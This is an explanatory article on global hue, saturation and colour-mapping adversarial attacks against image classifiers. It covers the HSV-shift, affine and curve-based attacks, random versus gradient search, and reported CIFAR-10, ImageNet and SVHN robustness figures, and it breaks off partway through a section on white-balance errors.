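# Global hue, saturation and colour-mapping attacks on image classifiers

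## What a global colour attack is

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) deliberately adopt this broad definition because much of the literature uses a narrower one, in which an adversarial example is a correctly classified image with a restricted, often tiny, change.

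A global colour attack makes adversarial examples by applying one colour rule to every pixel, regardless of position. For example, it might shift every hue a third of the way round the colour wheel or reduce every red value by a tenth. People can usually still recognise the picture, even though most of its pixels may have changed a great deal. Attacks that recolour chosen regions are not global. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019), for instance, uses the image's content to determine which colours to change and how far, so the same blue can end up different in the sky and on a shirt.

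### One function for all pixels

Most research on adversarial examples concerns additive attacks, which add a separate small change to each pixel:

(x1, …, xn) → (x1 + d1, …, xn + dn)

The attacker picks every d independently, within a limit on their size known as an Lp bound. The most common kind caps each change on its own, typically at 8/255 of the full range of a colour channel. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, set a different scheme beside it:

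(x1, …, xn) → (f(x1), …, f(xn))

In a global colour attack, the attacker chooses a single colour-mapping function f and applies it to every pixel. Each pixel x in a colour image is a triple of numbers, and f turns one triple into another. A threat model defines what an attacker may do. Under the functional threat model, the attacker may produce any image that results from applying one permitted function to all pixels.

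Suppose a grey image has three pixels with brightness 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first two belong to a flat surface and the third lies beyond an edge. An additive attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can turn the image into (0.5, 0.3, 0.8), which creates a step of 0.2 within the flat surface. A colour-mapping function f can't do that, because it maps both 0.4 pixels to the same value, f(0.4). It can, however, make larger changes. Multiplying each brightness by 0.8 gives (0.32, 0.32, 0.64), which darkens the third pixel by 0.16, more than the additive limit. The surface remains flat and the edge stays in the same place, though its step shrinks from 0.4 to 0.32.

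The definition guarantees only that equal colours stay equal. A function may also map 0.4 and 0.8 to the same number, which removes the edge between them, and a constant function erases the whole picture. Shading is more fragile, because a rounded surface appears as a run of slightly different values, perhaps 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44, which a jagged f can map to widely separated values. Edges and shading survive if f treats similar colours similarly, which is why ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's own attack, penalises functions that don't. Noise leaves few neighbouring pixels in a photograph exactly equal, so this smoothness protects more of the picture than the equality guarantee does.

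Additive attacks and recolouring can each reach images that the other cannot. For grey images that are not too dark, Laidlaw and Feizi prove the stronger result that an attacker who may rescale the whole image and then slightly change individual pixels can reach images that neither step reaches alone. In the example, scaling by 0.8 and then adding 0.1 to the first pixel gives (0.42, 0.32, 0.64). An additive attack cannot produce this image because the third pixel has changed by more than the additive limit, and scaling cannot produce it because two pixels that started equal now differ. Robustness to additive attacks therefore does not guarantee robustness to recolouring, and a test that combines the two is no longer a pure global colour attack.

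### Three ways of writing a colour

Digital images usually store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), here on a scale from 0 to 1. Most classifiers take RGB as input. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that the distance between two RGB triples is a poor guide to how different the colours look, and that RGB does not separate brightness from colour.

HSV describes the same colour by hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from red at 0 through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red at 1. Saturation runs from grey at 0 to the most vivid colour at 1, and value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) built the attack in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* on HSV because they regard value as carrying an object's structure, so hue and saturation can change without altering it.

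To convert RGB to HSV, let M be the largest of R, G and B, m the smallest, and C = M − m. Then:

- V = M
- S = C / M, or 0 if M = 0
- H = (((G − B) / C) mod 6) / 6 if red is largest
- H = ((B − R) / C + 2) / 6 if green is largest
- H = ((R − G) / C + 4) / 6 if blue is largest

If C = 0 the pixel is grey and has no hue, and software usually records 0. The way back needs one auxiliary function:

- k(n) = (n + 6H) mod 6
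- c(n) = V − V · S · max(0, min(k(n), 4 − k(n), 1))
- R = c(5), G = c(3), B = c(1)

A brownish orange, RGB (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), has a value of 0.8, a saturation of 0.75 and a hue of about 0.056. Adding 1/3 to the hue and converting back to RGB gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.4), a green. The value stays the same because it is just the largest channel, but the green looks lighter because the eye is more sensitive to green.

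The conversion causes two problems in practice. A hue shift alone doesn't change grey pixels, but raising the saturation tints them with whatever hue the software recorded for them, so a grey road can turn red. The formula for hue also changes whenever a different channel becomes the largest. Laidlaw and Feizi found the resulting jumps in the derivative awkward for gradient-based attacks, so they used an approximation when they tried HSV.

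Laidlaw and Feizi preferred the CIELUV colour space, which has one lightness coordinate, L, and two colour coordinates, u and v. Straight-line distance in it roughly matches perceived difference. Image libraries handle the conversion from RGB, but later procedures depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Laidlaw and Feizi use L/100, (u + 100)/200 and (v + 100)/200, so a change of 0.01 in a scaled coordinate means one unit of L but two units of u or v.

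### The families of rules

The simplest rule is inversion, f(x) = 1 − x in every channel, which has no adjustable parameters and produces a photographic negative. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained networks on regular images and tested them on negatives. Accuracy fell from 99.21% to 34.65% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 98.54% to 12.66% on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The deepest network they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, fell from 84.01% to 47.88%. Ten people who sorted the traffic signs while able to see a sample of every class scored 98.48% on regular colour images and 97.31% on negatives.

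Hosseini and colleagues attributed the smaller loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to its variety of colour. Its birds come in many colours, while pictures of the same traffic sign look much alike. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their number of classes and in many other ways. Hosseini and colleagues introduced the term "semantic adversarial examples" for transformed images that still show the same object. They also warned that inversion may change the true label in datasets with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet.

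Inversion is fixed, so it tests a classifier under one unfamiliar condition. The other families have parameters that the attacker can tune to search for the worst case. An affine rule, f(x) = ax + b, has a gain a, which changes the contrast, and an offset b, which brightens or darkens the image. The attacker can use one pair of values for the whole image or a separate pair for each channel. *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2020) also mixes the channels. It multiplies each RGB triple by a 3 × 3 matrix and then adds three offsets, for a total of twelve parameters.

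Chen and colleagues also split the image into k groups of pixels and give each group its own matrix. They assign each pixel to the nearest of k preset colours, so pixels of the same colour still end up the same colour and the attack remains global. The matrices contain up to 12k numbers in total. If every pixel is its own group, the method becomes additive noise.

The HSV-shift attack of Hosseini and Poovendran adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation of every pixel. Hue wraps round the colour wheel, and the attack clips saturation to the range from 0 to 1.

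A colour curve, as in photo-editing software, maps the old values of a channel to new ones. *Adversarial Color Enhancement* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) builds each curve from K straight pieces, 64 by default. No piece slopes downwards, so a curve cannot invert a channel. The paper gives a total of K parameters for three channels processed in parallel, which suggests that the channels share one curve, since three separate curves would need 3K. The K parameters must sum to 1, so only K − 1 of them are free.

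Curves act on each channel separately, so they cannot reproduce a general hue shift. A hue shift of 1/3 maps (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.8, 0.2). The red value 0.8 becomes 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, but a curve has only one output for 0.8.

A free three-dimensional mapping removes this restriction by letting each output channel depend on all three input channels. ReColorAdv stores a new colour for each point on a grid of input colours and interpolates between the points. Laidlaw and Feizi use a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 points in RGB and 16 × 32 × 32 in CIELUV, with three numbers per point.

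| Family | Rule | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 1 − x in every channel | 0 |
| Affine, shared by all channels | ax + b | 2 |
| Channel gains | a separate a for each channel | 3 |
| Affine, per channel | a separate a and b for each channel | 6 |
| Affine, channels mixed | 3 × 3 matrix plus three offsets | 12 |
| Hue and saturation shift | (h + δh, s + δs, v) | 2 |
| Colour curve of K pieces | new value depends on one old value | K − 1 per curve (63 at K = 64) |
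| Free three-dimensional mapping | new colour for each grid point | 46,875 (RGB) or 49,152 (CIELUV) |

The number of parameters measures how flexible a rule is, not how far it can move a colour. Two parameters can send every hue to the opposite side of the wheel, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi let their 46,875 parameters move each RGB channel by at most 0.1. Image size matters too. A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 channel values, far fewer than the grid has parameters. If nearly all of its 1,024 pixels differ in colour, requiring equal colours to stay equal rules out almost nothing, and the attack's other limits have to keep the image intact.

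How an attacker finds good parameter values depends on their access to the classifier. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals and can compute how each parameter affects the error. With query access, the attacker can only submit images, often a limited number, and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker tunes the images on an available model and then uses them against another model that they haven't seen.

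### Three standards for the attacked image

A classifier's mistake on a recoloured image means little unless the tester has specified what the recolouring must preserve. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five situations an attacker may face, and three of them provide standards for recolouring.

Under the loosest constraint, the attack must preserve the label, so a picture of a dog must still clearly show a dog, however strange the dog looks. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers are on the attacker's side and tolerate obvious alterations as long as they can enjoy the fight.

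Other attackers need an unsuspicious image, one that a person who hasn't seen the original would take for an ordinary picture. A negative of a street scene fails this standard even though it preserves the labels. A lemon recoloured green may pass for an ordinary lime, but its label has changed, so a classifier that outputs "lime" is correct. A colour test that aims at unsuspicious images therefore has to check the label separately.

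The strictest standard is that people cannot see the change even when the original and altered images are side by side. An altered image that meets this standard keeps its label and looks as natural as the original.

In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran sought to change the label a classifier gives an image while people still see the same object in it. They also wanted the results to be "smooth and natural-looking", so they shift all pixels in the same way and look for a small change in saturation. They do not limit the change in hue, however, so the method can produce unnatural colours. Laidlaw and Feizi raised this objection a year later, pointing to green skies and purple grass among the earlier results.

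In 2019 they themselves aimed for the strictest standard, an image "indistinguishable from the original". Their evidence falls somewhat short of that. They supported the claim with sample pictures and LPIPS, a computed distance that correlates with human judgement, but did not ask people to compare images side by side. For the RGB version, they claimed only that the changes remain almost indistinguishable, and one of their examples shows bright green blotches.

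Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, argue that adversarial images should instead be unsuspicious, because people in real situations see them without the originals. They also place ReColorAdv in this class, whatever its makers intended. Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning*, list colour changes under content-preserving attacks, which is the label standard. According to *SoK* (2024), a review of adversarial-example research, attacks have historically aimed at indistinguishable or content-preserving changes, and work on non-suspicious images is more recent.

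The limits on f are therefore a better guide to what an attack was allowed to do than the category its paper claims. A hue shift that can reach any point on the colour wheel and a ReColorAdv run capped at 0.1 per channel give the attacker very different freedom, so the two methods can't be ranked by how much accuracy each removes.

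## Shifting hue and saturation

Hosseini and Poovendran based the HSV-shift attack on the shape bias, people's tendency to sort objects by shape rather than colour. A classifier with the same bias should still recognise a green frog recoloured violet. The attack searches for one hue shift and one saturation shift that together make the classifier misclassify the image.

### The search, step by step

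Hosseini and Poovendran formulate the attack as an optimisation problem whose solution is the pair of hue and saturation shifts that changes the classifier's answer with the smallest change in saturation. They approximate the solution by random search, with at most N = 1,000 trials.

1. Convert the image to HSV, with all three coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. At trial i, counting from 0, draw a hue shift δh uniformly between 0 and 1.
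3. Draw a saturation shift δs uniformly between −i/N and i/N.
4. Add δh to the hue of every pixel and drop the whole part, so that 1.2 becomes 0.2.
5. Add δs to the saturation of every pixel and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Leave value alone.
6. Convert the image back to RGB and classify it. If the label differs from the label of the unmodified image, return the new image and stop.
7. If all N trials fail, return nothing.

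The hue draw covers the whole colour wheel, since a shift of 0.9 forwards is the same as a shift of 0.1 backwards. Small shifts are no more likely than large ones, so half of all draws move every hue by more than a quarter of the wheel, enough to take red past yellow-green in one direction or past violet in the other.

Unlike the hue range, the range for the saturation shift grows with the trial number. The shift is zero at trial 0, so the first attempt changes only the hue. It cannot exceed 0.1 at trial 100 or 0.5 at trial 500. If a hue shift alone can change an image's predicted class, the search will therefore usually succeed early, with little change in saturation, but if the image needs a saturation shift of 0.3, the search cannot succeed before trial 300. The search stops at its first success, so the shift it returns tends to be small but is not necessarily the smallest that would work.

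This schedule rarely tries large saturation shifts. Suppose a classifier mislabels an image only if saturation drops by at least 0.8 and the hue shift falls within a particular tenth of the hue wheel. A thousand trials with δs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 would land in that region about ten times on average. Under the widening schedule, only the last 200 trials can reach it. They land there about 1.1 times on average, and the search misses the region entirely about one time in three. An image may therefore stay correctly classified through all 1,000 trials even though some pair of shifts would fool the classifier.

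Large shifts also damage the picture most. With a negative δs, every pixel whose saturation is below |δs| becomes grey, so pale colours that differed only in hue become the same grey. At δs = −1 the whole image is grey. Greys are recorded with a hue of 0, so a positive δs tints them with hue δh. With δh = 0.5 and δs = 0.1, a mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.45, 0.5, 0.5), a faint cyan. Hosseini and Poovendran chose the widening interval to keep such damage small.

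Step 6 compares the new label with the classifier's first answer. If that answer was wrong, the search can "succeed" by switching the classifier to the correct label. Hosseini and Poovendran treat images that are misclassified from the start as adversarial examples with zero perturbation. Anyone who computes accuracy under attack should likewise count these images as errors and attack only the rest.

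### One pixel, and why fixing value does not fix brightness

A yellowish green pixel with RGB (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) has a largest channel of 0.6 and a smallest of 0.2, so its value is 0.6 and its saturation is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Green is the largest channel, so the hue is ((0.2 − 0.4)/0.4 + 2)/6 = 0.25. If δh is +0.5 and δs is −0.2, the hue becomes 0.75, the saturation becomes about 0.47, and the value stays at 0.6. Converted back to RGB, the pixel is about (0.46, 0.32, 0.60), a muted violet.

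The violet is much darker than the green. Luma, a weighted sum of the three channels, gives a rough measure of how light a colour looks. With the weights of Rec. 709, the standard for high-definition television, it is 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B. The green pixel has a luma of 0.53. The hue shift alone lowers it to 0.27, because it swaps a strong green channel for a strong blue one. Lowering the saturation then raises the two weaker channels, which brings the violet's luma up to 0.37.

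If a leaf of that green is next to a violet flower with RGB (0.4, 0.2, 0.6), a hue shift of 0.5 with no change in saturation swaps their colours. The leaf starts out lighter than the flower and ends up darker. Both colours have a value of 0.6, so the value channel has no edge between them before or after the shift.

A hue shift can reverse light and dark across an edge, as a photographic negative does, which weakens the idea that value carries an object's structure while hue and saturation carry only its colour. This reversal may account for some of the accuracy that classifiers lose to the attack. Converting the input to greyscale by luma would therefore not make a classifier immune. Attacks can keep lightness fixed more faithfully in other colour spaces. In ColorFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues change only the two colour coordinates of Lab, which, like CIELUV, has a separate lightness coordinate.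 They also object that even small changes of hue and saturation in HSV can produce conspicuously unnatural colours.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three networks. The first was an ordinary VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers. The second was a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against additive attacks. The third was a VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran trained on both original and colour-shifted images.

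| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack, up to 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Madry and colleagues' model | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 8.6% for the second network, but its results table and the discussion of the results give 8.4%. Hosseini and Poovendran included this network to check that their attack was not just adding noise-like changes. If it were, a model that resists small per-pixel changes should have resisted the attack, but its accuracy fell by 79 percentage points.

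The 5.7% accuracy is a worst-case figure, and VGG16 could still classify most images correctly under most colour shifts. More than 14% of images fooled it on the first trial, which changed only the hue, so a single random hue shift leaves its accuracy at roughly 80%. Accuracy falls the rest of the way because the attacker gets up to 999 more attempts at each image and needs only one to succeed. If one shift in 200 fools the classifier on a given image, and every trial has that same chance, 1,000 trials will find such a shift more than 99% of the time.

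The saturation interval widens as the trials proceed after the first. Hosseini and Poovendran's plot of success against the number of trials therefore combines the effect of more attempts with the effect of a wider saturation range. Someone repeating the test can separate the two by drawing 1,000 hue shifts with saturation unchanged, and by recording δh and δs for every success.

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020), which deals with geometric changes such as rotation, calls this kind of search "worst-of-k". The attacker draws k transformations independently from a fixed range and keeps the most damaging one. With k = 1 the change is random, and as k grows the search approaches an exhaustive one. The HSV-shift attack is a worst-of-1,000 search, except that its range widens as it goes. An accuracy figure for such an attack means little without k and the range.

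Hosseini and Poovendran also tested a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. It succeeded in 35.4% of cases on images that VGG16 had classified correctly. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so the attack could produce just over three of them per image on average. Adjusting only two numbers, the hue and saturation shifts, therefore gave the attacker considerable but far from full control over the output.

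For the third network, Hosseini and Poovendran drew new random shifts in every pass through the training data, with δh from the whole colour wheel and δs between −1 and 1. They did not search for harmful shifts, yet accuracy under the 1,000-trial attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while accuracy on original images fell by 3.7 points. They suggest that the network may have become used to this family of changes without learning to rely on shape, and they expect other label-preserving changes to fool it.

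### Searching with gradients

An attacker with white-box access can replace random draws with steps guided by the classifier's error. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) does this in a composite attack that applies several changes to an image in sequence: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and additive noise. Each component can also run alone, in which case the first four are global colour attacks with one parameter each.

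All four use the same update:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(dL/dδ))

Here δ is the parameter and L is the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier assigns less probability to the true label. The derivative dL/dδ shows whether a slightly larger δ would raise or lower the loss. The update moves δ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and the clip function moves δ to the nearest end of its permitted range if it falls outside. This is projected gradient descent, the standard method for additive attacks, applied to one number per image instead of one per pixel. The search starts from a random point in the range and takes T steps, with T set to ten in the tests. Hsiung and colleagues set α to 2.5 times the width of the range divided by 2T.

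| Parameter | Rule | Range | Step for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue, in radians | hue + δ | −π to π | π/4 |
| Saturation | saturation × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |
| Brightness | R, G and B + δ | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | R, G and B × δ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |

The hue range spans the whole wheel, as in the HSV-shift attack. The attack limits saturation much more tightly, and multiplies it instead of adding to it. For the yellowish green above, a factor of 0.7 has the same effect as the shift of −0.2, taking the saturation from 0.67 to 0.47. For a pale pixel with a saturation of 0.1, the factor gives 0.07, whereas the shift gives 0. Multiplication also leaves grey pixels grey, because their saturation is 0.

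Hsiung and colleagues write the new hue as the old hue plus δ, clipped to the range from 0 to 2π, so hues that run past the end of the scale stop at red instead of continuing round the wheel. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) repeats the clipped formula and gives −2π to 2π as the widest range for δ. If hues wrapped round, a range half as wide would give the same colours. With clipping, a shift of 2π would turn every coloured pixel red. Shifting pure blue by π shows which rule a program follows, because wrapping gives yellow and clipping gives red. This test is worth running on any borrowed code, including *Composite-Adv* by Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, which builds on version 0.6.3 of the image library Kornia.

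Hsiung and colleagues report accuracy under each attack alone on CIFAR-10, ImageNet (1,000 classes) and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They use ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and WideResNet-34 for SVHN. Below, "additive" models were adversarially trained against additive attacks only. "Composite" models are those that Hsiung and colleagues then trained further on all six components of their attack, in random order.

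| Dataset and training | Original | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.2% | 81.8% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, additive | 87.0% | 70.8% | 84.8% | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, composite | 82.3% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet, additive | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% |
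| ImageNet, composite | 60.0% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 58.1% |
| SVHN, standard | 95.4% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| SVHN, additive | 90.3% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| SVHN, composite | 93.4% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

On the two datasets of natural photographs, hue shifts do the most damage to the standard and additive models. But hue also has by far the widest range, so the table can't show that networks depend more on hue than on saturation. On SVHN, the same hue range lowers the standard network's accuracy by only 2.1 points, probably because house numbers come in all colours and a digit's colour has no bearing on its label.

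Adversarial training against additive attacks did not make the networks more robust to colour changes, and it made them less robust to brightness changes. A uniform change in brightness lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 3.1 points and the additively trained network's by 10.0. On SVHN the losses are 3.2 and 13.1 points.

On CIFAR-10, the hue attack lowers the accuracy of the network with composite training by only about one point, but that network's accuracy on original images is almost 13 points below that of standard training. On ImageNet, the composite and standard models have nearly the same accuracy under the hue attack, at 51.0% and 50.9%. The attack causes the composite model to misclassify fewer of the images it first gets right, but that model classifies fewer original images correctly.

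Searching for adversarial changes during training, rather than applying random ones, seems to matter too. Hsiung and colleagues also trained WideResNet-34 models on CIFAR-10 images with random colour changes and rotations. They attacked these models with all four colour components plus rotation, in random order. The best of them was 54.6% accurate under this attack, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on the composite attack. Because the comparison includes rotation, it does not isolate the effect of colour.

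In an independent reimplementation on GitHub, named after Hosseini and Poovendran's paper, the hue attack lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.72% to 81.65%. Hsiung and colleagues report a similar final accuracy of 81.8%, but their network starts at 95.2%, so it loses 13 points instead of 11. The reimplementation's sample images include a hue shift of 3.142 and two saturation factors of 0.700, all at the edge of the permitted range. This suggests that a wider saturation range might fool the network on more images.

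Applying two colour components in sequence lowers accuracy more than applying either alone. Hue followed by saturation lowers the standard ImageNet model's accuracy to 45.8%, five points below hue alone. The order of these two makes no difference because each changes a coordinate that the other leaves unchanged, but order does matter for brightness and contrast. A channel value of 0.5 becomes 0.49 if the attack first adds 0.2 and then multiplies by 0.7, and 0.55 if it multiplies first. The full composite attack can therefore search over the order of its components as well as their strengths.

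### Where HSV has awkward derivatives

A gradient attack that shifts only hue has to differentiate only the conversion from HSV back to RGB, because the hue, saturation and value of the original pixels are fixed. This conversion is fairly well behaved. As the hue goes once round the wheel, each channel stays at its highest level for a third of the turn and at its lowest for another third, and changes linearly between the two. At almost any hue, exactly one channel is changing, at a rate of 6 · V · S per full turn, where V is value and S is saturation.

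For the yellowish green at hue 0.25, only red changes with hue, at a rate of 6 · 0.6 · 0.67 = 2.4. Raising the hue by 0.05 lowers red by 0.12, from 0.40 to 0.28, and leaves green and blue unchanged. At hue 1/3, red stops falling at its minimum of 0.2 and blue begins to rise, so the derivatives of both channels jump. Such jumps occur at every sixth of the hue wheel, but pixels of different hues reach them at different shifts, so they largely even out over a varied photograph. Grey pixels have S = 0 and contribute nothing to the derivative.

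Clipping removes more pixels from the calculation. If a white sky already has all three channels at 1, raising the brightness doesn't change it, so its derivative with respect to brightness is zero. The same happens to fully saturated pixels when saturation rises.

The conversion from RGB to HSV causes a more serious problem. A barely greenish grey, (0.50, 0.51, 0.50), has a hue of 1/3. Raising its red channel by 0.01, a change nobody would notice, lowers the hue to 1/6, which is yellow. The closer a colour is to grey, the more sensitive its hue is to small changes. Saturation has the same problem near black. The colours (0.01, 0, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) both look black, but the first has a saturation of 1 and the second a saturation of 0. Laidlaw and Feizi replaced this conversion with an approximation that arranges colours in a hexagonal pyramid instead of the usual cone.

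These derivatives matter when an adjustable step precedes the conversion, for instance when an attacker tunes a brightness offset and a later hue shift at the same time. Hsiung and colleagues avoid the problem in their main method by tuning one component at a time, on the image the earlier components produced.

Colour changes of this kind can also be built into a neural network, because they consist of simple pieces. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) expresses changes in hue, saturation and lightness (a colour space closely related to HSV), as well as brightness and contrast, using common activation functions, the nonlinear steps that networks already contain. It adds these changes as extra layers in front of the classifier. The purpose is verification, which means proving that no parameter value within a given range changes the label,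 and a search cannot prove this however many trials it runs.

### When to use random search

A gradient gives the direction to move from the current point, but the worst hue may lie on the far side of the wheel, beyond several hues that the classifier handles well. The search is harder still because the update uses the gradient's sign. With a single parameter, the sign is either plus or minus, so each step of the hue attack moves the shift by exactly an eighth of the wheel unless the end of the range cuts it short. Ten steps test at most eleven shifts, and once the search has stepped over a peak in the loss, it moves back and forth across it.

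Published results suggest that gradient search does not reliably find the most damaging hue. Ten gradient steps over the hue fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. In Hosseini and Poovendran's test, one random hue shift fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of images. A reliable search should do much better than one random draw, although the comparison is only indicative because the networks differ. Hsiung and colleagues, however, traced runs from 20 starting points for each parameter and concluded that the gradient updates do help to find the worst case.

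When Hsiung and colleagues tuned four colour parameters and rotation jointly instead of one after another, the success rate against the standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 37.4% to 25.1%. The components were in random order both times and the permitted ranges were the same, so the drop must come from the search. They suggest that optimising more variables at once is harder. They also found that the success rate drops by about 2% if the attack continues after a success, since later steps can move away from a shift that worked. An implementation should therefore stop at the first misclassification or keep the best image found so far.

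Geometric attacks also have few parameters, and experience with them suggests that trying many values works better than following gradients. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a grid search finds more adversarial rotations and translations than projected gradient descent. Its grid combines 5 values for each of two translation directions with 31 rotations, giving 775 images for every original, while the gradient method it describes takes only five steps.

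Hsiung and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for their five parameters because of the computation a grid requires. A grid with K values for each of n parameters requires Kⁿ classifications. Their gradient search takes n · T · R steps, with T steps per parameter in each of R restarts from new random points. With ten values per parameter, ten steps and five restarts, five parameters require 100,000 classifications on the grid and 250 gradient steps. For two parameters both figures are 100, but a gradient step takes more computation than a classification because it also computes the derivative.

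For hue alone, or hue and saturation together, random search or a grid is the better choice. Testing 36 hues spaced ten degrees apart covers the entire colour wheel and gives both the average and worst-case accuracy. Anyone can repeat a grid exactly, but random search is easier to extend because the tester can add trials until the accuracy stops falling.

Random search is also the natural choice when the tester has only query access, since Hosseini and Poovendran's algorithm uses just the classifier's predicted label. Each image the attack fails to get misclassified uses all 1,000 queries, so robust models take the most queries to test.

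Gradients are worth using with four or more parameters, or with ranges so narrow that the loss has few peaks within them. They also suit adversarial training, where every batch of images must be attacked and hundreds of trials for each would take too long. Hsiung and colleagues use seven steps per component in their adversarial training. In a robustness test, a gradient search over hue needs several restarts, and trying a few dozen random hues on the same images will show whether the search has missed anything.

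## Channel gains, offsets and coloured films

An affine rule can give each colour channel its own gain a and offset b:

x' = ax + b

Software then clips the result, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Cameras, lamps and dirty lenses commonly change colours in roughly this way.

| Change in the picture | Gain a | Offset b |
|---|---|---|
| More or less exposure | same in all channels | 0 |
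| Contrast around mid-grey | same in all channels | 0.5(1 − a) |
| Coloured light or wrong white balance | differs between channels | 0 |
| Clear coloured filter | differs between channels, at most 1 | 0 |
| Haze or a translucent film | same in all channels, below 1 | differs if the haze or film is coloured |

White balance is a camera's correction for the colour of the light. It multiplies the channels by different amounts so that white paper looks white under a yellowish lamp as well as in daylight.

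The match with real cameras is only approximate. Stored pixel values roughly follow the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so doubling the light multiplies the stored value by about 1.37. With this power law alone, a gain in the light would still be a gain in the stored values, but cameras also apply their own tone curves and colour adjustments.

### Clipping

A gain of 1.5 clips every value above 2/3 to 1, so a cloud with shades of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 becomes a flat white patch. An offset of −0.3 turns every shadow below 0.3 black. Clipping can also change a hue, because it may affect only one channel. A gain of 1.5 would turn the brownish orange (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) into (1.2, 0.6, 0.3), but clipping makes it (1, 0.6, 0.3), which is yellower.

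If a channel already contains both 0 and 1, a rule with a positive gain avoids clipping only when b is at least 0 and a + b is at most 1. The gain then cannot exceed 1, so the rule can lower contrast but not raise it. Any such rule with a gain below 1 mixes the old value with a fixed value C between 0 and 1:

x' = ax + (1 − a)C

Apart from rounding, a program that knows a and C can undo this change exactly, so if a classifier fails on the new image, the detail it needed was still there. Clipping removes detail, and a person may no longer recognise the object either. A tester should therefore record what share of channel values a rule newly sets to 0 or 1. Even the moderate ranges used by Hsiung and colleagues clip bright areas. Their largest brightness offset, 0.2, sets all channel values above 0.8 to 1, and their largest contrast factor, 1.3, does the same to values above 0.77.

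Cameras also clip. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by taking 202,000 photographs of 2,000 images shown on a screen in a dark room. They switched the ceiling lamps on and off and varied the aperture, the shutter speed and the ISO, which sets the sensor's sensitivity. In the test images, ISO runs from 250 to 16,000, shutter speed from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second, and aperture from f/16 to f/5. Together, these ranges make the signal at the brightest setting about 160,000 times as strong as at the darkest. They report that some photographs lost essential features of the object.

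These photographs are a useful check on simulated exposure changes, but they don't isolate the affine rule, because a high ISO also adds noise, a slow shutter can blur movement, and a wide aperture leaves less of the scene in focus. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) adds ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes these as printed images under six kinds of lighting. In both test sets, each scene and lighting condition has five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, so a tester can compare a classifier's accuracy on automatic and manual shots.

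### White-balance errors

In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) studied what happens when a camera applies the wrong white balance. People tend to discard photographs with strong colour casts, so the image collections used to train classifiers contain few of them.

Separate gains imitate this error poorly once the camera has finished processing the picture. The camera applies white balance to the raw sensor values and then makes further, nonlinear changes to colour and tone. Afifi and Brown therefore use a richer rule, in which each new channel is a weighted sum of nine terms:

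R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²

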